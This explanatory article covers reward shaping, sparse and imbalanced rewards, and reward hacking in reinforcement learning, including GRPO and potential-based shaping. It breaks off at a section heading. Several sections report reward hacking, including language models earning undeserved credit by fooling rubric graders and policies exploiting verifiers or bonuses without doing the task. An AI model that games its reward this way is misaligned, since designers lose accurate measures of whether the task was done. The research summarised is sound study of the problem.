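# Reward shaping and threshold exploitation under sparse or imbalanced reinforcement learning signals

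## What are sparse and imbalanced rewards, and why do they cause trouble?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, something outside it returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes behavior that led to high reward more likely. Engineers use these methods to train game players, robots, classifiers and the language models behind chatbots. Almost everything the agent learns this way comes from the reward, so rewards have to arrive often enough and for the right behavior.

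A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost everything the agent does, so the agent learns nothing from most attempts. A reward signal is imbalanced when one kind of case or answer earns reward much more often than another. Designers respond by adding extra rewards along the way (reward shaping), changing the weights, or giving a reward whenever some score passes a cut-off. Each of these can introduce a new fault. With a cut-off in particular, the agent can earn the reward by any method that gets the score past it, including methods that have little to do with the task.

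### States, actions and returns

At each moment the agent is in a state, such as a position on a board, and picks an action. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The environment responds with a new state and a reward $r$. The return is the sum of the rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

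The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting slightly favors reaching the reward sooner. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

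A language model fits the same scheme. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). For mathematics or reasoning problems, the reward is usually zero for every token until the answer is complete. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

### Learning values, or adjusting the policy directly

One family of learners estimates how good each action is. Q-learning keeps a value $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which leads to a new state $s'$, it makes the correction

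$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b}\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Bigr)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1, and $b$ runs over the actions available in the new state. The new value is a blend of the old estimate and a fresh one, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Murphy works this through on a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and all estimates starting at zero. In the first episode, every correction is zero until the agent steps into the goal, and the value of that step becomes 1. In the second episode the middle square gets a value of 0.9, and in the third the first square gets 0.81. The value spreads backwards from the goal, and it can't begin to spread until the agent has reached the goal. This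 is why Q-learning agents usually take a random action some fraction of the time, rather than always taking the one with the highest current estimate.

Policy-gradient methods need no table of values. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that rewarded behaviour becomes more probable. The classic version, REINFORCE, makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\,\bigl(G_k - b(s_k)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

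The gradient at the end of the expression points in the direction that makes action $a_k$ more likely, and the factor in front of it sets the size and sign of the update. The baseline $b(s_k)$ is typically an estimate of the return the agent would expect from that state. Subtracting it makes the update much less noisy without changing the update's average direction. The difference $G_k - b(s_k)$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the baseline. If every action in a state earns a high return, each has an advantage near zero and the policy barely changes.

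Learning that baseline normally takes a second network, which is expensive when the policy is already a large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of $G$ answers to the same question (64 in that work), and the group supplies its own baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

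With a single reward at the end, every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Take four answers, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, and the update pushes towards the right answers exactly as hard as it pushes away from the wrong ones. (This divides by four when computing the variance. Some software divides by three, which gives ±0.87 instead.)

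When all four answers earn the same reward, the formula becomes zero over zero. Implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator, so the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, on the grounds that a relative advantage has no meaning otherwise.

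### Too little reward, or reward for the wrong share of cases

If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with two options at each step and a reward of 1 only at the end, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. After a thousand independent attempts, it still has a 38% chance of never having received a reward. If GRPO sampled this agent in groups of eight, more than 99% of the groups would contain no success, and every advantage in them would be zero. With ten more steps, the probability of success falls to about one in a million, so the agent may never receive a reward even though the reward function is correct.

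This is a different problem from the reward arriving late. A language model that answers a question correctly half the time also gets zero for every token but the last, yet its groups look like the balanced one above and it learns without much difficulty. Late reward does make it harder to tell which steps deserved the credit, but whether there is anything to learn from depends on the pass rate, the share of rollouts that receive the success reward.

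Rewards can be imbalanced even when they are frequent. For example, an agent might have to flag rare events such as fraudulent payments, earning one point for each correct answer. If 1% of payments are fraudulent (the base rate), a policy that never reports fraud earns the point 99% of the time without detecting any fraud.

Accuracy does not show this, so people who work on classification use other measures. A true positive is a real event that the detector reports, and a false positive is a false alarm. Recall is the share of real events that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real events. The table compares the constant answer with a hypothetical, fairly useful detector on 1,000 cases, 10 of which are events.

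| | Always answers "no" | Catches 8 events, with 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 990 | 978 |
| True positives | 0 | 8 |
| False positives | 0 | 20 |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined (no reports) | 29% |

At one point per correct answer, the useful detector earns less.

Most detectors produce a score or a probability, and someone has to choose the decision threshold above which a case counts as an event. A lower threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms, so recall goes up and precision usually goes down. The same terms apply to rewards when a verifier (a program, a classifier or another model) decides whether an attempt earns one, and a false positive is then a failed attempt that receives the reward.

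The imbalance can also be between two rewards rather than two classes of case. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that earn one reward for a correct answer and another, which is easier to get, for a short one. In the simplest version of their model, no answer earns both rewards. If an attempt at a correct answer succeeds nine times in ten, it earns 0.9 on average, while a short answer always earns 1.0. They prove that an idealised GRPO, with the sampling noise averaged out, then ends up at the short answer from any starting point, even if the policy mostly attempts correct answers at first.

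That proof covers a policy with only three possible actions, so we can't infer much about a real model from it alone, but the paper's training runs support the same conclusion. Neither reward was faulty on its own, but when the two were summed, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B reached 0.220 on pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four tries. When the model earned credit for brevity only on correct answers, it reached 0.581.

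### Reward hacking

Each of these examples has a true objective, which is what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which is the measurable quantity the agent trains on. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes reward hacking as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. The term is also commonly used when the proxy reward rises but the true objective doesn't improve. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

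Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put this formally. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

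The proxy and the true objective rank the two policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2, so this pair of proxy and true objective is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the true objective; at worst there is a tie.

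The definition of hackability is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so doesn't distinguish between policies. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable, and knowing that a particular one is hackable doesn't help much in predicting whether training will go wrong. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The definition can be more informative when applied to a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two, a reference policy and the policy that maximises the repaired proxy, and proves that no reversal occurs between them.

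The definition does not distinguish an exploit from a policy that is optimal for a badly chosen reward. Suppose the strongest evidence the fraud detector ever sees raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 30%. Even then, "no" is right 70% of the time, so if each correct answer earns one point, the best available policy is to always say "no". The detector earns its points legitimately under this rule, and the mistake is in the rule itself. An exploit, in the narrower sense, involves an error in whatever decides the reward, as when a verifier rewards an attempt that it should have rejected.

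Both count under the formal definition. The two columns of the table are already a reversed pair for any designer who cares enough about catching fraud. Li and colleagues deliberately place their multi-reward hacking at the optimum of the summed reward, while Skalse and colleagues point out that some well-known examples of hacking were not optimal under the proxy.

The distinction still matters because each problem needs a different fix. If the agent has reached the true optimum of a bad reward, the reward has to change, and longer training or a stricter checker won't help. If the reward rule is well chosen but the verifier accepts wrong answers, the verifier needs work. If another policy would earn more under the same reward, the agent has failed to find it, and better exploration might help. Calculating the best achievable score shows which case applies to the fraud detector, but nobody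 can do that calculation for a language model, where the causes also mix within a single run.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimated how much of the credit a model gained during training was undeserved. A grading model scored answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger graders checked the criteria that answers had newly started to pass. On medical questions with a weak grader, the panel judged about 39% of this new credit undeserved early in training, and the share rose by roughly 25 percentage points by the end. The pattern was similar at three model sizes. The panel could be wrong, but it had to be unanimous, so these figures are probably low. Still, a good part of the new credit was deserved, so the training reward rose both because the model improved at the task and because it got better at fooling the grader.

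### Three ways for training to fail

Sparse and imbalanced rewards can cause three problems. The agent may learn nothing, because no rollout succeeds and they all receive the same reward. It may settle on a constant answer, like the detector that never reports fraud. Or it may find an exploit and earn the reward without doing the task.

An exploit can take over even when the correct behaviour is available and earns full reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines this case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using a fixed pass-or-fail verifier. An answer that fools the verifier earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not favour either. Which behaviour takes over depends on how the updates treat two equally rewarded behaviours, and the paper derives conditions under which they favour the exploit.

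## When does an added reward change what the agent learns to do?

Shaping rewards give an agent something to learn from when it rarely reaches the task's own reward, but they also count towards its return. If the agent can collect enough of them without finishing the task, its best policy is to leave the task unfinished.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) found by accident that an added reward can change what an agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, their agent had to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest. Klassen's (2016)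 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behavior.

A simulated soccer player from the same period failed similarly. Its designers added a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and the agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could.

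OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the circling boat. In the game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets laid out along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

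DeepMind (2020) describes the boat game's points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This doesn't quite fit OpenAI's account, in which the game does not directly reward progress around the course and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The boat's score was its whole reward, whereas the bicycle agent had a bad bonus added to a sound task. A method that makes added rewards safe could have helped the bicycle agent, but it would not have stopped the boat from circling.

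### A bonus for progress, worked through

Put an agent in a corridor, five steps from a goal. The task's own reward is 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The designer adds 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight to the goal earns

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} 0.99^i + 10 \times 0.99^4 \approx 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51$$

Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every second step:

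$$1 + 0 + 0.99^2 + 0 + 0.99^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.25$$

Even an agent right next to the goal earns more by turning around, since stepping into the goal earns 11 and stepping back and forth from there earns 49.75. The best policy is to walk to the last square before the goal and go back and forth there, for a total of 51.73. Because this loop maximizes the summed reward, the reward itself has to change.

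The designer could raise the reward at the goal, and above about 48.75 finishing is worth more than looping. But that threshold depends on the discount factor, and at 0.999 it rises to almost 500. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every step back works much better, and reduces the value of the loop to 0.50. This small remainder comes from discounting, since each penalty arrives one step after the reward it cancels.

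### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a rule that removes the problem exactly. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which attaches a number to each state, usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

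The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over the first $N$ steps. The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters it, and once with a minus sign, when the agent leaves. The discounts match, so these terms cancel and only the two ends remain:

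$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the agent acts forever, with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so the shaped return is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so its choices cannot affect that term.

The same argument applies from any state onwards and for any policy. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the original value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, the shaped value is $Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. A policy that falls short of the best shaped return by some amount therefore falls short of the best original return by the same amount, so, as Klassen points out, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. The shaped and original rewards put all policies in the same order, so they are not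 hackable with respect to each other, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues. If the original reward is a poor proxy, as it was in the boat race, shaping preserves its faults too.

For the corridor, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The table compares the returns for an agent that starts five steps from the goal.

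| Policy | Task reward only | With +1 per step forward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Forward and back from the start | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |
| Walk to the last square, then back and forth | 0 | 51.73 | 5.00 |

The potential adds exactly 5, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every policy's return, so walking to the goal still beats both loops by the original 9.61. The loops gain from shaping because the discount makes each penalty slightly smaller, but the agent would have collected the same total shaping reward by finishing.

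Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. In the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they claim that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the rewards, may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. So for any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some task reward in which it leads the agent to a suboptimal policy. (Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, a common aid to exploration, usually fall in this group.) Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, walking to the goal remains optimal with a bonus of 0.2 per step forward, but not with a bonus of 0.21. Few designers know their environment well enough to do this calculation, but those who do can use the simple bonus.

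### Conditions that designers often miss

The discount in the shaping reward has to be the agent's own. If the designer leaves it out and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the terms no longer cancel, and the sum comes to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The second term rewards the agent for spending time in states with high potential, which is why 0.50 was left over when the designer subtracted 1 for each step back.

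A more serious problem arises in finite episodes, because the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not shrink to zero and the agent's actions determine which state it ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, entering the first earns $1000\gamma$ and entering the second earns $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent chooses the state with no reward for any discount factor above about 0.10.

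The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when a time limit ends it in what may be an ordinary state in the middle of the task. That state can keep its normal potential in episodes where the agent passes through it. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, but found that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also differ in potential.

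Designers may also want to update the potential during training, for instance when a program estimates it from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if each potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived in the state:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

If the software reuses the potential a state had when the agent entered it, the added rewards still cancel when the agent leaves. If it instead looks up the latest potential, it might add 2 when the agent enters a state and subtract 5 when the agent leaves, and the difference remains in the return. The proof shows that the potential never has to settle, although some earlier researchers had thought it must do so before the agent's policy could.

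Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state are appealing because designers often know which actions are good but not which states are. But the sum of the added rewards then leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9 and potentials of 3 and 0. Their shaped values are 7 and 9, so an agent that picks the larger value chooses the wrong action. The designer can fix this by adding the potentials back when the agent compares actions, which restores 10 and 9, but this requires changing the agent's ordinary rule for choosing actions.

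### The same effect from different starting values

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not address how shaping affects learning along the way. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) answers this question for Q-learning with a table of values. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every value in its table. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates throughout training.

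Suppose the agent in the corridor steps from three squares away to two and earns no task reward. The shaped learner starts with zeros in its table and receives 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, so its error, the new estimate minus the old one, is 1.02. The other learner starts with −3 and −2 in the two squares, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × (−2) − (−3), which is also 1.02. Both learners' entries change by the same amount, so the tables still differ by $\Phi(s)$, and the same holds at every later step.

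The two tables differ by the same amount for every action in a state, so any rule that depends only on the differences between actions behaves the same with either table. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimated value and the usual methods of adding random exploration. For small, discrete problems, Wiewiora therefore advises setting the starting values and leaving the rewards unchanged. He thinks shaping may still be useful in continuous problems, where there is no table to fill in. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training, because no set of starting values can account for the later changes.

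When rewards are sparse, a learner's initial value estimates strongly affect how long it takes to find the goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results that if these estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries another action whenever one turns out worse than estimated. A potential function can have the same effect as either kind of initial estimate, so shaping can severely slow learning without changing which policy is optimal.

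### Policy gradients average the shaping away

Potential-based shaping has even less effect on methods that adjust the policy directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) show in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that it leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can increase the update's variance.

The REINFORCE update shows why. From any state $s_t$ onwards, shaping changes the return from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential enters the update in the same place as a baseline. Like any baseline, it does not change the average update, because the action probabilities must sum to 1, and raising one lowers the others. But a badly chosen baseline adds noise instead of removing it. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first gives a return of 10 and the second 0. If the policy's single parameter raises the probability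 of the first action along a logistic curve, the gradient factor is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second.

| Potential of the state | Update after first action | Update after second action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −20 | 15 | −10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

A potential of 5, the true average return, removes the noise. With a potential of −20, the agent often moves a long way in the wrong direction, and its moves are correct only on average over many attempts. If the algorithm already learns a good baseline from the shaped returns, that baseline cancels the potential, so shaping makes no difference.

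This is a particular problem when rewards are sparse. If an agent has never reached the goal and the potential is zero where each episode ends, its return from state $s_t$ is exactly $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever it does next. The individual shaping rewards rise and fall with its progress, but the full return carries no information about which action was better. (Under GRPO the constant disappears even sooner, because all rollouts in a group start from the same state and have the same amount subtracted.) Many policy-gradient methods replace the later part of the return with a learned value estimate. A potential can still help these methods by compensating for a poor initial estimate, much as it does in Q-learning.

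### What is the guarantee worth?

Potential-based shaping protects against the bicycle problem, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. It preserves the ranking of policies, but a particular training run may still end differently than it would have without shaping. When several agents learn together, that difference can be permanent. Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria (stable outcomes where no agent gains by changing its policy alone), but can change which one the agents reach.

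Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on how good the potential is. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state. With it, the best action earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action earns less, so the agent could learn the task by looking one step ahead. Knowing this function would nearly solve the task already, but a rough approximation may be enough. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where the agent loses 1 per step and moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and randomly otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential and a harder grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They reported substantial reductions in learning time.

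On a more demanding problem, controlling a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms. This is what one would expect from the corridor, where raising the simple bonus from 0.20 to 0.21 turns it from harmless to ruinous, while the designer can double or halve a potential without changing the best policy. For an engineer with a dozen reward terms to tune, this may well matter more than faster learning.

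### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding the same number to every potential doesn't change which states look promising, but it can determine whether shaping works. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyze a Q-learner's first update. If every value starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, an action's value rises after its first trial only if the shaped reward is more than $(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$. The agent tends to repeat the action if its value rises and try another if it falls. It can therefore turn away from a step in the right direction simply because the starting values were too high or because every step carries a penalty.

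Their correction is to use the potential

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{step}}$$

where $r_{\text{step}}$ is the task's ordinary reward per step. The shift adds exactly $b$ to the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode. With this value of $b$, the first update is positive exactly when the original shaping reward is positive. The potential at the end of an episode must stay at zero, so the shift doesn't cancel there. Adding $b$ directly to all rewards, with no adjustment at the end, would be a different change and could alter the best policy.

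The first test used square grids and tabular Q-learning, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a limit of 250 steps per episode. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it gave perfect guidance. When only the goal carried a reward, just one value of $b$ for each starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, and it was the one given by the formula. Since the starting values were −1, 0 and 1, the correct shifts to the reward were only −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Agents with the same potential but a slightly wrong constant failed to learn the task in the time available.

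When every step instead gave a reward of −1, the correct $b$ was close to 1, and some runs converged very quickly while others never did. A $b$ of 1 lowers every potential by 20, and because the final potential is zero, an agent gets an extra reward of 20 for ending an episode anywhere. This is no advantage over a whole episode, since an agent that continues collects the same amount as an extra 1 per step. But early in training its estimates don't yet include those later rewards, and some agents kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. The theorem guarantees only that agents find the goal eventually, which all of them would have done by chance.

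Müller and Kudenko then tested shaping with deep Q-networks, where a neural network estimates the values and the designer can't simply set them at the start. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential increased as the pole got closer to vertical. Shifts of zero or below gave faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while any positive shift left performance near zero. Positive shifts probably failed because they add a reward for ending the episode, which the agent can do by dropping the pole.

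In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and it did best with 1, the value predicted from the step penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this shift adds 100 to the reward for ending an episode, five times as much as on the grid, yet the runs did not get stuck as they did there, and the paper does not explain why. These are small benchmark problems, and the people who chose the potentials knew the solution. The results are good evidence that the shift matters, but they don't show that a designer could find the right one in a large problem, where the network's value estimates for states it has never visited change throughout training.

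## Why do added rewards still misfire in practice?

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies by total return, but only if the learning method uses that return unchanged. GRPO rescales it first, which can make a harmless bonus dominant. Many added rewards also aren't differences of potentials. They may be written by a language model, depend on which states the agent has already visited, or be assigned by a second model to each step of an argument.

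### How GRPO enlarges a small bonus

Suppose four rollouts all fail a task, and a small added reward gives them returns of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.015, from each return and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.0112.

| Return | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 0.02 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 0.03 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

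When two rollouts out of four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so this group of failures pushes the policy about as hard as a group with real successes. Making the bonus ten times smaller doesn't help, because the returns then differ by 0.001, but the standard deviation also shrinks to a tenth and the advantages stay the same. A smaller bonus reduces the update only because of the small constant in the denominator. If that constant is one millionth, the designer has to shrink the bonus about 11,000-fold to halve the update.

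An exact potential would leave no differences to enlarge, since all four rollouts start in the same state and would earn the same total from it. But this protection disappears if the software standardizes each step's reward separately. A step that raises the potential then gets a positive advantage, and the later fall in potential lowers the advantage of a different step.

### A reward for predicting the next observation

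Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a bonus of this kind on language-model agents. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where success earns 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent then earned

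$$r_{\text{pred}}(t) = 0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

These rewards total at most 0.1 per episode, which is 1% of the reward for success. The theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't cover them, even though they look similar, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state.

The software standardized the rewards across all steps of the group's four rollouts, up to 200 values in all. The largest possible standardized value among $n$ numbers is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.5 for four returns and about 14 for 200 steps. For example, if two steps receive +0.1, two receive −0.1 and the other 196 receive nothing, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the four rewarded or penalized steps have advantages of ±7.1. Wang measured advantages of ±5 to ±9 in groups where every rollout failed.

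The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34% early on, then fell to zero by training step 85. By the end, it predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps of each episode and completed no tasks. Wang's title comes from an old puzzle about why, if brains try to minimize surprise, animals don't just stay in dark rooms. The collapse reinforced itself because the agent succeeded less often as it became more predictable, which produced more groups with no success, and in those groups the update rewarded almost nothing but predictability.

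All eleven runs that kept both this reward and the standard normalization collapsed. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave advantages of similar size and led to the same collapse, as expected from the algebra. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter agents did on 140 ALFWorld games after training.

| Prediction reward? | Treatment of the group's rewards | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Standard GRPO (three runs) | 41–49% |
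| Yes | Standard GRPO | 0.7% |
| Yes | Standard GRPO, without groups where all rollouts failed | 41% |
| Yes | Subtract the mean only | 53% |
| No | Subtract the mean only | 58% |

Wang's preferred remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This has to be done from the start, because switching to it after the collapse brought no recovery. The remedy only removes the harm caused by the prediction reward, and the last two rows show no benefit from adding that reward.

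Enlarging a small reward isn't always harmful, though. Standard GRPO enlarged the environment's 0.1 penalty for invalid actions in the healthy runs too. The effect depends on how the agent can earn the enlarged reward. When Wang replaced the prediction scores with equally variable random scores that the agent couldn't influence, success in training fell to 23% but didn't collapse to zero.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents with the prediction reward ended at 1% or less, while the baselines reached 60% in an easy version and 29% in a hard one. Because WebShop gives partial credit, this problem can occur whenever the bonus varies more than the task reward within a group, even if not every rollout in the group fails.

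Most of the control runs used a single random seed, and all used the same model family and software framework. But healthy runs that differed only in their seed were 4 to 17 points apart, far less than the 52-point gap between the collapsed agent and the rescued one. The mechanism is arithmetic and should carry over to other models, though the timing of the collapse may not.

### Rewards written by a language model

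Designing a shaping reward by hand takes expertise, so some researchers ask a language model to write one as a short program. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how these programs go wrong. They worked mostly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the reward function from a description of the task, then trained the agent on it with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

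Two faults were common. The first, called reward flooding, occurs when small rewards for ordinary steps swamp the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. In other cases, the model got the environment wrong, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Less often, a bonus was too weak to have any effect.

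Their remedy treats the reward function as code to debug. The agent trains for 500 episodes, and a program then checks the results against simple rules. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then rewrites the function, up to three times, before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

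| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | With debugging | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The gains in the first two rows are large, but the diagnosis may account for little of them. The debugging prompt also included a general list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues kept that list but removed the specific warnings, KeyCorridor still reached 71%. When they removed both, it reached only 12%. They then gave the same list and a full description of the environment to both the one-attempt and the debugging versions, using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences between the two versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

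The warnings can also make the reward worse. Simulated running tasks have no success flag, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the rule triggered a reward-hacking warning every time. In response, the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

### One-time bonuses and bonuses for every step

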